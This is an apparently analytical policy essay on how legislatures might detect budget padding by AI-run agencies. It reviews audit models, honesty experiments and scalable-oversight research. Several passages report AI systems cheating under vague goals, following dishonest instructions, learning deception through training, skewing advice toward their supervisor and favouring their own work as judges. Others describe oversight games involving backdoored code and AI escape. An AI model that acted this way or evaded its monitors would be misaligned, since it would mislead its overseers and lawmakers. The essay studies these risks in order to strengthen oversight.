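In models of penalties, the smaller the share of budget lines a committee audits, the larger the penalty needed to deter padding. A committee that can audit 200 of 1,000 lines checks a fifth of them, and the agency stops gaining from padding, on average, if the penalty is four times the padding. If the agency submits 4,000 lines, the committee checks only a twentieth, and the penalty has to be 19 times the padding.

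This overstates the problem if the agency has only split the same money into smaller lines. Each line then contains a quarter of the old padding, so a penalty about a fifth larger than before would be enough, as long as the penalty did not shrink with the size of the line. The committee could also choose which lines to audit by their dollar amounts.

Revisions are harder to deal with because a new version can make a finished audit obsolete, and one that arrives the week before a markup leaves no time for another audit. Appropriators could use their instructions on the format of budget justifications to refuse changes after a set date or require a list of every changed figure. OMB's clearance process would also slow revisions. An agency would probably find it easier to flood committee staff with long answers to their questions than with formal budget requests.

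Staff could use AI to read the extra material. Kolt calls using AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but warns that the monitors are susceptible to the same risks. Experiments are needed to determine how well AI checkers perform.

### Claims that are cheap to check

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, which people can verify without understanding how an AI system found them. Parts of a budget can be checked the same way. If an agency's system proposes to buy 4,000 laptops at $900 each, an auditor can check the multiplication and look up the price without knowing anything about the system. For claims like these, AI could make audits cheaper without making them less reliable.

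An agency may also claim that a 10 percent cut would double the waiting time for a permit. If Congress grants the full amount, nobody finds out whether that is true. If Congress makes the cut and the wait doubles, the cut may have caused it, or the agency may have let the queue grow. Slack in the imaginary benefits office is hard to verify for a similar reason, because the version of the office that decides a claim for $48 instead of $60 does not exist.

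Catalini and colleagues express the difficulty in a formula. The human cost of verifying a task is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before the result becomes known and S is the checker's experience. For the price of a laptop, t is a few minutes. For the benefits of a program to train inspectors it may be five years, which makes verification very expensive even if the work itself takes an afternoon. They conclude that most fields with such long delays are uneconomic to audit, and that AI systems there can easily produce short-term measures that look like success.

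The formula is an assumption of their model, and it is too pessimistic where an auditor can compare offices instead of waiting. If one regional office lost a tenth of its staff three years ago, its records give some idea of what a similar cut would do elsewhere. Auditors can also study stopgap laws that hold agencies at last year's budget, although these laws affect many agencies at once.

An AI-run agency could also state in advance how long the queue would be at several levels of funding. A year later, monitors could compare the forecast for the budget Congress chose with the actual queue. Over a few years, this would show whether the forecasts were biased in the agency's favor. But a system that was accurate about budgets close to last year's could still be badly wrong about a deep cut, and forecasts about deep cuts are the most likely to influence a vote.

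### Whether an AI system would pad a request

In the formal models, officials have a reason to want money or slack. An AI system has no salary or career, and nothing about preparing budgets requires it to favor large ones. Wuttke and colleagues argue that when an AI system in government departs from its principal's goals, the departure is "technically induced rather than motivational", caused for example by biased training data or a badly defined objective.

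A legislature would gain a lot from an agency that reported its best estimate. In Banks's example with k = 20, a legislature that knew requests were honest would keep the 20 it otherwise loses to slack and audits. Some estimates would still be too low and others too high. But the legislature would have to establish that the requests were honest, and the people who instruct the system still have the old motives.

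In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. In one task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent reported honestly when they did it themselves, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, but only 12 to 16 percent were when they could give it a vague goal between accuracy and profit. An agency head who tells a system to "make the strongest case for full funding" is also giving it a vague goal.

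The machines also followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions 42 percent of the time, and the language model GPT-4 did so 93 percent of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 percent for people and 61 percent for GPT-4. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task. Congress or OMB could require such a ban in the instructions of any system that prepares budgets, though the people who would have to add it might want padded budgets.

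Those models are old by now, and newer ones differ widely. In the November 2026 experiment *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every trial. Other AI agents also influenced some models. DeepSeek agents cheated 78 percent of the time alongside a silent peer, 98 percent after a message from a cheating peer, and 45 percent after a message from an honest one. The tasks were not budget requests, so the rates are weak evidence about budget padding. But a monitor would want to know which model an agency used and whether the systems in its offices exchanged messages.

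Training can create a similar pressure even when no one instructs the model to be dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, even though the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. If a contractor used records of which requests Congress had funded in full to train a budget system, the system could similarly learn to pad its requests. A system trained only to imitate old justifications might copy any padding they contained.

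How an agency divides the work may matter too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated a supply chain in which AI agents ran successive stages. When each agent had only its own information, upgrading an upstream agent cut costs at its own stage but raised them for the chain as a whole. This did not happen when the agents shared information. Separate AI systems in a department's bureaus might likewise protect their own budgets at the department's expense, even if no one told them to.

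So the case for honest AI requests depends on the particular system and who set it up. As Kolt points out, monitoring identifies problems but does not punish them, and a fine does not by default deter an AI agent. A penalty can deter padding only if it reaches the officials who chose the system, wrote its instructions or approved the result. However, the instructions exist in writing, and the training records may too. A committee could subpoena them, but it cannot subpoena a human budget officer's private intentions.

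### Bounded and radical asymmetry

All these arguments depend on monitors being able to understand an agency's costs, given enough time and access. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines what happens when they can't. Rost argues that theories of government rest on the unstated assumption that overseers and the people they oversee have roughly comparable minds. The paper's main case is a future superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, which is very different from an AI system that prepares a permit office's budget, but Rost intends the framework to apply to more modest systems too.

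Rost calls asymmetry bounded when the overseer knows less than the agent but can still evaluate it independently. Asymmetry becomes radical when the overseer can't do so well enough to sustain the usual checks. Rost treats the difference as a matter of degree, with no sharp threshold.

Central banks are the main example of the bounded kind. Their economists know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but anyone can see whether inflation is on target. Legislators have staff economists to help them question the bank's leaders, whom they can eventually replace. Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions, and argues that these work as separate checks on a central bank. A bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to testify. Public health authorities are harder to judge because their work changes the outcomes on which they are judged. Outsiders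 still evaluate them routinely by comparing what happened with what probably would have happened otherwise.

Rost argues that under radical asymmetry the checks fail together because they all depend on the overseer's ability to evaluate the agent. A committee that cannot follow the agent's reasoning gains nothing from full access to it or from testimony, and the agent may be able to get around any sanction. Rost also expects such an agent to anticipate and shape the measures of its own performance.

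Part of this is true by definition, since Rost calls an asymmetry radical when it degrades checks that used to work. The substantive claim is that the checks fail together. Rost also considers the objection that a ruler nobody can understand would necessarily fail standards drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish a central bank from a sentencing algorithm, but not that any system beyond human understanding could meet them.

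Most budget review seems to fall on the bounded side. A request is mostly prices, quantities and forecasts, which people can follow if they have the data. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque from reasoning that humans could not follow even with full access, and an agency's cost estimate is much more likely to be the first kind. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical tool for predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its developer claimed trade secrecy, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it with warnings about its limitations. A committee could face the same obstacle if an agency bought its costing system from a contractor. It could address this through the terms of the contract, long before superhuman reasoning became a concern.

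The checks on budgets also still work independently of one another to some extent. Transparency failed when the Pentagon withheld details of its Golden Dome plans, but appropriators could still order a spending plan because they control the money whether or not they understand the estimate. In Banks's open procedure, even a legislature that cannot audit gains something by making a counteroffer.

That result holds only if the legislature notices when it has not received the service. Monitors can count permits and measure queues without the agency's help, at least in principle. They would have more trouble judging the quality of decisions if the agency's own system both made and scored them. A new weapon that nobody has used in a war is harder still to judge, because there are no comparable offices, few past invoices and no results to look at. If an AI system planned such a program and estimated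 its cost, the program could come close to Rost's radical case even if the system was no cleverer than the auditors.

Audits of an agency could also become less reliable over time, even if its AI system stayed the same. Wuttke and colleagues warn that governments which replace their experts with AI find it harder to reverse the decision. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of experienced checkers to shrink as AI takes over the junior work in which people learn a field. If a benefits office stops employing people who can cost a claim, it will have nobody to explain its estimates to GAO, and in time GAO may have trouble hiring anyone who has done that work.

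## Laboratory experiments on people who request and grant budgets

The formal models assume that an agency pads its request whenever it benefits from doing so. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested this assumption by having people, mostly students, play the agency and the legislature, and paying them according to the outcome. Unlike anyone monitoring a real agency, the experimenters know the true cost of every project, so they can measure slack exactly.

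### Control of the agenda

In Niskanen's model, the agency makes the legislature a single offer that is barely better than no service, and the legislature accepts it. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested this by giving one participant a monopoly over what a group could vote on. That participant could bargain with the group but could not impose his or her preferred outcome.

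A related experiment by the same two researchers suggests why. They gave three-person committees a choice between a stable outcome, which no majority wanted to replace, and a fair one, which gave every member a reasonable payoff. Eight of ten committees chose the fair outcome. Salant and Goodstein later proposed another explanation, that people ignore small differences in payoff. Under either explanation, Niskanen's agency would have trouble getting its budget approved, because its offer is both unfair and only slightly better than nothing.

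An agency can also influence a committee through its expertise. *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence* (Altfeld and Miller 1984) varied an outsider's expertise and control of the agenda. A monopoly on either was enough to move a committee away from the choice its majority would otherwise make. Having both did not necessarily help the outsider more than having one. Altfeld and Miller think this is because agenda control leads to combative bargaining, while expertise works only if the committee trusts the expert. An AI-run agency that haggled hard over its budget might therefore lose some of the trust that made its cost figures persuasive.

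Formal models give some reason to expect competition between agencies to help. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested this with three-person committees and found that duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough to produce competition. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016) tested competing sources of advice and found that two informed committees helped a legislature make better decisions, even though the committees' interests conflicted with the legislature's. The committees passed on less information when their preferences were more extreme.

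### How much people pad

Accounting researchers study the same problem inside companies. Most of their experiments follow a model that Antle and Eppen published in 1985. A superior and a subordinate both know what a project will earn, but only the subordinate learns what it will cost. The subordinate proposes a budget. If the superior funds the project, the subordinate keeps the slack (the budget minus the cost), and the superior keeps whatever the project earns above the budget. If both cared only about money, the subordinate would always request nearly everything the project earned, and the superior would accept.

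Real subordinates ask for less, a finding that Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, trace back to experiments by Young in 1985 and by Chow, Cooper and Waller in 1988. Chow and colleagues also found that people built in less slack under truth-inducing pay, a scheme that makes an accurate forecast the most profitable one. For example, an official might earn $2 for every claim the office promises to decide and $1 for every claim beyond the promise, but lose $3 for every claim short of it. If the office decides all 100 claims it can, the official earns $200 after promising 100, $180 after promising 80 and $190 after promising 110.

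An appropriations committee would find schemes like this awkward to use because they need an output that someone can count and an official whose pay depends on it. Choosing to use one may also discourage honesty. In the experiment reported in *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, the incentive itself made people report more truthfully, but the superior's decision to use it sent a signal that made them less honest.

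Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser showed in 2001 that people often gave up money to report costs honestly or partly honestly. Their subjects generally did not lie more when lying paid more, but they were less honest under a contract that gave them a smaller share of the surplus.

Subordinates may ask for little slack because they dislike lying or because they want to share the profit fairly. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, separated these motives by varying the form of the request. Some subordinates had to state the project's cost, and so could lie, while others only proposed how to divide the profit. Stating a cost reduced slack when the subordinate had the final say over the budget, but not when the superior did. Rankin and colleagues suggest that subordinates who faced possible rejection saw the request as a negotiation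 rather than an ethical question. If agencies respond the same way, a reluctance to lie might not restrain their requests, because legislatures always have the final say.

Douthit and Stevens challenged that result with 120 students, half acting as superiors and half as subordinates. Each project earned 200 experimental dollars and cost anything from 0 to 200, with every amount equally likely. The superior could accept or reject the subordinate's budget request but never learned the true cost. The students played 20 rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. Subordinates also received a fixed salary of 100 from the superior's funds. In half of the sessions, they did not know how much the superior had to begin with, which made it hard to judge what a fair split would be.

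| Form of the request | Superior's funds | Slack taken, as a share of the maximum | Requests rejected | Superior's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to split the profit | Known | 56% | 34% | 35.0 |
| Offer to split the profit | Hidden | 61% | 32% | 30.3 |
| Statement of cost | Known | 49% | 22% | 44.7 |
| Statement of cost | Hidden | 41% | 29% | 49.1 |

When the superior's funds were hidden, requiring subordinates to state a cost reduced slack by 20 percentage points and raised the superior's gain by more than 60 percent. When the funds were known, the reduction was only 7 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.094). Douthit and Stevens argue that hidden funds are more realistic because subordinates rarely know how a budget affects their superior's pay. An agency's budget doesn't affect legislators' pay, so a legislature's position is probably closer to the hidden condition.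 But each figure in the table comes from only 15 subordinates.

Honesty explains only part of the subordinates' restraint. Those who had no opportunity to lie still left about 40 percent of the available slack unclaimed, presumably because they feared rejection or wanted to be fair. Superiors did reject between a fifth and a third of requests, although accepting would almost always have earned them something. These rejections eliminated roughly 15 to 20 percent of the total profit available.

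In a second experiment, Douthit and Stevens let superiors set the salary. Subordinates took less slack when they were better off, but the savings were smaller than the cost of the higher pay. Subordinates still took much less slack when they stated a cost. Superiors, however, were more likely to reject a stated cost than a profit offer that implied the same budget.

The practical lesson for committees is to make agencies state what each service costs, because a bare request for money is easier to treat as an opening bid. Budget justifications already do this to some extent. However, an official who only approves a figure from an AI system may feel less responsible for its truth than one who worked it out, and none of these experiments tested that.

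### When the slack goes to the office

In the basic experiment, the subordinate personally keeps the slack. Agency officials usually can't, though they can spend it on extra staff, easier workloads or a program they believe in. One might therefore expect them to be more honest than the students.

Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when they shared the benefit of slack with other employees. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a lie is easier to justify to oneself when it also helps colleagues. Church, Kuang and Liu (2019), in *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, found less honesty when the benefits of slack were indirect and when people reported in money terms. Federal budget requests are also made in money terms, and the benefits of any slack in them are indirect.

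### What the superior knows

If people care about appearing honest, a superior who knows more should get more honest reports even without punishing anyone. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, tested this by giving some superiors an information system that helped them judge how honest a report was. Managers reported more honestly with the system than without it, but a precise system produced less honesty than a coarse one. A manager can pad a report a little and still look honest under a coarse system, but has to give up almost all padding to look honest under a precise one, so some managers stop trying.

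Later experiments had mixed results. *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit?* (2021) again found more honest reporting when the experimenters assigned the system at random. In *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty* (2016), however, a system made managers less honest when their report determined whether the firm made a profit or a loss, and more honest otherwise. Without the system, managers may have exaggerated less to spare the firm a loss, and being watched seems to have weakened that motive.

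These results matter for AI-assisted oversight because better tools would give monitors more precise estimates of what services cost. A committee that looked at those estimates but didn't cut requests to match them might get less honest requests than it does now. If it did make those cuts, the agency's honesty would matter much less.

Audits have a mixed record in the laboratory. The models predict less padding when audits work better, but *Honesty Is the Best Policy* found that stronger incentive pay made people less truthful and honest peers made them more truthful, while the effectiveness of the audit team had no significant effect on reporting. One null result is weak evidence against the models, especially as field studies can test audits at much higher stakes. *Using budgets for performance evaluation* found that when superiors used the same budget both to allocate resources and to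 judge performance, slack disappeared and subordinates worked harder. Congress could try something similar by funding the output an agency promised and then checking whether the agency delivered it.

### Students and budget offices

The stakes in these experiments are tiny. Douthit and Stevens paid $1 for every 5 experimental dollars, but only for one of the 20 rounds, chosen at random. Padding a request by 100 experimental dollars was therefore worth $20 if that round was chosen, or $1 on average. Many people will give up a dollar to feel honest, but far fewer budget officers would give up 30 colleagues' jobs for the same reason.

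Other differences could make real officials more careful than students. Douthit and Stevens matched strangers in every round to remove the effects of reputation, whereas an agency faces many of the same appropriators and staff year after year. If they catch an agency padding its request, they may penalize it in several later budgets.

The people who grant the money may differ from students too. *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?* reports parallel experiments in which American state legislators and undergraduates decided how much to contribute to a common pool. The legislators were more cooperative and more consistent. They reacted less to the social features of the game but were more likely to respond to additional information. They might therefore be less likely than students to reject a useful request out of annoyance, though contributing to a common pool is rather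 different from deciding on a budget request.

The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much agencies pad their requests. The comparisons between conditions are more useful, particularly the finding that people ask for less when they would have to make a false statement to ask for more.

### AI systems as reporters

Researchers do not seem to have compared an AI system with people in the subordinate's role in this budgeting experiment, so nobody can yet say which would pad its budget requests more. The closest evidence comes from other games.

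*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested language models as advisers in a standard game about biased advice. The adviser knows a number, ω, that the decision-maker does not. The adviser wants the decision-maker to choose ω + b, where b is the adviser's bias. In theory, the adviser should reveal only a range, because the decision-maker would recognize any exact figure as biased. In the baseline versions of the game, the models announced ω + b almost exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their messages fell within 0.002 of ω + b. With a bias of 0.12, the models other than Llama revealed about 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to find ω, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing.

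An agency that padded its requests this transparently would be easy to oversee. But the models may have been stating the result that best met their goal, which in the advice game is only slightly above the truth. If so, a system instructed to get the largest possible budget would ask for the maximum of 200 whatever the project cost, and the committee could not work out the true cost by subtracting a predictable amount of padding.

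Whom a system works for may also affect its advice. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), AI advisers in a simulated company shifted their advice more when their supervisor stood to gain than when a peer did. The documents they read differed only in the person's name and the phrase about whether the adviser reported to that person. Every model showed the effect, although the researchers had hand-picked the models and parts of the analysis were exploratory. An agency's budget system would work for the agency head, so a monitor should look for this kind of bias even if nobody ordered the system to pad the request. The die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues suggest that machines carry out such orders more readily than human agents do.

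Some bad estimates will be honest mistakes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading AI agents to predict, at each step of a task, the range of resources they would still need. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at these predictions (r ≈ 0.35), though training can improve them. A committee cannot tell from one inflated estimate whether the system was padding or mistaken, which is another reason to compare several years of forecasts with the results.

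An AI system can also make honesty easier to demonstrate. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Erlei with experts who knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. Human experts who cared about their customers outcompeted selfish ones by delegating decisions to an AI agent with a transparent, written objective. When AI experts had no transparent objective, customers trusted them less than they trusted human experts. An agency head could publish the objective given to the budget system, but monitors would need a way to confirm that the system used it.

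A legislature could protect itself even if AI systems showed none of the restraint that people do. Douthit and Stevens's experiment has the same spread of costs as Banks's auditing model, but no audits. With the project's value rescaled to 100, superiors in the experiment gained between 15 and 25 on average. They would have gained almost nothing if both players had been purely selfish. In Banks's open procedure, a legislature that trusts nobody and cannot afford an audit also gains 25 by making a counteroffer. A legislature that could no longer rely on human honesty could therefore gain about as much this way, provided it noticed any cut in the service.

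## Tests of weaker checkers overseeing stronger AI systems

A counteroffer protects a legislature that knows nothing about an agency's costs. Checking the agency's figures would protect it better, but the system that produced them may be more capable than the legislature's staff or AI models. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. In a typical experiment, weak judges rule on questions whose answers the researchers already know, and the researchers count the correct rulings. That count is the closest thing available to a measurement of λ, the chance that an audit works.

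### Ways to use a weaker judge

Suppose a passport office requests $4 million for overtime, and a committee has only a modest AI model to check the figure. The model could judge the request just from reading it, or it could question the agency's system first, which researchers call consultancy. A budget hearing is a kind of consultancy, because the witness defends one figure and the members ask questions.

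In critique, a second AI system reads the request and lists its faults. It might point out that the office counted the summer peak twice. The judge then decides whether each objection holds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Committee staff would have to spend time checking each invented problem before dismissing it.

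In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers. One argues that the office needs $4 million and the other that it needs less. They answer each other for several rounds, then a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. A judge who would not have noticed the double-counted summer may recognize the mistake once the other debater points it out.

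### What debate adds

The early experiments mostly used questions about long stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, people who had read a story argued about it in front of judges who had not. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which only one person argued. Many of the mistakes in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), whereas in a debate the opponent can quote that evidence.

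In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models that had access to a story debated which of two answers to a question about it was correct. The judges saw only the question, the answers and the debate, which included quotations that a program had checked against the story. Compared with judging from the question and answers alone, debate raised accuracy from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent for weaker AI judges.

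Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested more kinds of questions, including mathematics and coding, with weak AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the source text. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results of this second comparison were mixed. An appropriations committee lacks most of the agency's files, so it is in the position where debate helped most.

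Accuracy in these experiments can be misleading because the researchers usually made a consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Agencies may be right more often than that. If 80 of an agency's 100 claims are true, a committee that believes all of them is right 80 percent of the time. A judge that is 76 percent accurate on both true and false claims would be right less often. It would catch about 15 of the 20 false claims, but it would also reject about 19 true ones. The committee could use such a judge to decide which claims to investigate, but it should not cut a budget based on the judge's verdict alone.

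Newer experiments give conflicting results on whether AI judges learn much from a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone, and found that debate gave a weaker judge better labels for training a stronger model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used the same debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before and after the debate, because a judge who already knows the answer can score well without learning anything from the debate. It found that people corrected their mistakes but the weaker AI models did not. If that result holds for budgets, a committee should have its own staff read the debate instead of relying on a weaker AI model's verdict.

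Weak judges may do better when AI consultants cooperate than when they argue. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checked the consensus they reached. Compared with debate, this improved results for the weakest judge by 6.3 percent on average but lowered them for two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The comparison used only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, which are now old. The method may also miss errors that both consultants make, since they would have no disagreement to resolve.

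*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps a single AI system but limits how much its arguments can influence the verdict. The user accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. If that limit is 30 percent and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five of them at most

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

of the time, or about once in 400. For the overtime request, the checks might compare it with payroll totals, shift rosters and last year's applications. They would not be independent if the agency had produced all three from one faulty staffing file.

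### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much weaker an overseer can be and still succeed. They had AI models of varying ability play four games against one another, and gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

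p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the opponent's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24 percent of the time if it is 200 points behind and 9 percent if it is 400 behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines showing how skill at overseeing, and at beating an overseer, changed with general ability.

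In debate, the debaters' ratings stayed about level as the models became more capable, while the judges' ratings rose on most question sets, so a better judge helped even against very capable debaters. In the game Backdoor Code, one model altered a program so that it failed on a particular input, and an overseer decided whether the program looked suspicious. Here, greater general ability helped the model that altered the program more than it helped the overseer. However, the stronger models gained because more of their altered programs worked, and overseers spotted the working ones about as often as before.

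Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of oversight would succeed, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 percent of the time give a chain that works 51 percent of the time. The table shows their estimates for the best number of steps when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. With that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

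| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would score 50 percent in the debate test, so its result is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The estimates are also extrapolations from tests of single steps. Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue and that the steps in a chain do not affect one another. They also told the opposing models to be deceptive. The estimates are therefore better evidence that a large gap is dangerous than of how dangerous it is.

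Reviewing a finished budget justification is more like Backdoor Code than debate, because nobody points out where the fault might be. But the gap between an agency and a committee may be far smaller than 400 points, since both can rent leading models from the same few companies. A large gap could open if the committee's security rules limited it to a model several years old, or if a contractor supplied the agency with a system that nobody else could buy. Congress could address either problem.

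### Errors that the agency and its overseer share

If a legislature closed the capability gap by renting the agency's own model, its checker would tend to make the same mistakes as the system it was checking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike, so the problem may grow as legislatures and agencies buy better systems.

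Suppose two checkers each miss a padded budget line with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses. They both miss it with probability

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each checker misses 20 percent of padded budget lines and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 4 percent of them. The pair misses 12 percent if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 20 percent if it is 1. At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches nothing the first one missed, so it only creates false confidence.

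Even the best models make enough mistakes to justify a good second checker. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran 28 models five times each on office tasks that required reading a policy and updating a record system. The most successful model, Fable 5, got the right result all five times on 57.8 percent of the tasks, according to Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move*. But a committee's system could confirm an agency system's wrong result because both had misread the same pay rule.

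Buying the second checker from another company may help. The security firm Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same software for flaws. All three flagged only one of 121 distinct potential issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Each model ran only once, so some of the difference may be luck, and a second run of the same model might also have found new issues. Echo's result is compatible with the one from Goel and colleagues. In a long search, different models look in different places, so a second one is likely to find something the first missed. When two models answer the same narrow question, their agreement is weaker evidence. The searches cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Claude Mythos 5.1, so running several models need not be expensive, but investigating everything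 they find would probably cost a committee much more.

AI judges can also favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased in this way and that greater ability sometimes made the bias worse.

A Carnegie Mellon University test shows how hard it can be to rule out an AI judge's bias toward its own work or that of related models. Nine AI systems each attempted 15 open scientific problems, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, judged all 135 papers. It found no violations in 21 papers, of which 11 were its own and six came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. GPT-6 Astra may have done the best work, but scientists agreed with its ratings of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

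If an agency and a committee rented the same model, the committee's copy might therefore miss the agency's mistakes and accept its reasoning more readily than a different model would. The danger is greatest for judgments, such as whether a forecast of demand is plausible, and smaller for calculations on payroll records, where the result depends much less on which model runs them. Under the present disclosure rules, the committee might not know that both sides used the same model.

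A monitor with the agency's data could also rent the same model and run it on that data with neutral instructions, perhaps 20 times to average out random variation. If the neutral runs put overtime at about $3.2 million and the agency asked for $4 million, the monitor would have reason to ask what the agency had told its system to do. This would reveal padding that came from the instructions, but not a mistake that the model made every time.

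### Checkers that guess

The audits considered so far reveal nothing when they fail. An AI checker can do worse by confidently reporting a wrong cost. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they lack the answer to a factual question. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October the firm measured 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

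These differences have little to do with how many questions a model answers correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest gives 236 wrong answers. One that answers 500 correctly and guesses wrong on 4 percent of the rest gives 20. A committee might well prefer the second model, although it would leave staff with 480 unanswered questions.

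The audit formula can include the harm from wrong findings. If g is the probability of a confident wrong finding, the expected net gain from an audit is

λ × padding − g × harm − k

Suppose an audit costs 10 and works 60 percent of the time, and the committee uses it on a request it suspects is padded by 30. If the audit reveals nothing in the other 40 percent of cases, the expected gain is 8. If half of those failures instead lead the committee to make a mistaken cut that does 30 worth of harm, the expected gain falls to 2. If the audit cost 20 (k = 20), its expected value would be negative even without mistaken cuts.

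A checker with access to the budget documents can look up many of its answers, so the rates from a general knowledge test should not go directly into this formula. But budget documents leave many questions open, so a monitor choosing a system should test how often the system reports that a document does not contain the answer.

### From test questions to budget requests

In most oversight experiments, the judge chooses from a list of answers, and the researchers know which is correct. The answer to a budget question is a number, and when the question is how much slack a request contains, nobody knows that number. A committee could break the question into smaller ones. If it believed that an efficient claims office would cost between $48 and $60 a claim, it could hold a debate on whether the cost was above $54, then two more debates to narrow the range to $1.50. If the judge were right 76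 percent of the time and each mistake were independent of the others, all three verdicts would be correct only 44 percent of the time.

Debate also needs a second debater who knows the facts. In the experiments with stories, the judges could not see the text, but both debaters could. Only the agency has the files behind a budget request, so an AI system arguing for the committee would be like a debater who had not read the story. It could attack the agency's logic and compare the request with earlier ones, but it could not quote the agency's payroll records. To reproduce the conditions of the experiments, Congress would have to give the committee's system the same records the agency's system has, possibly through an inspector general.

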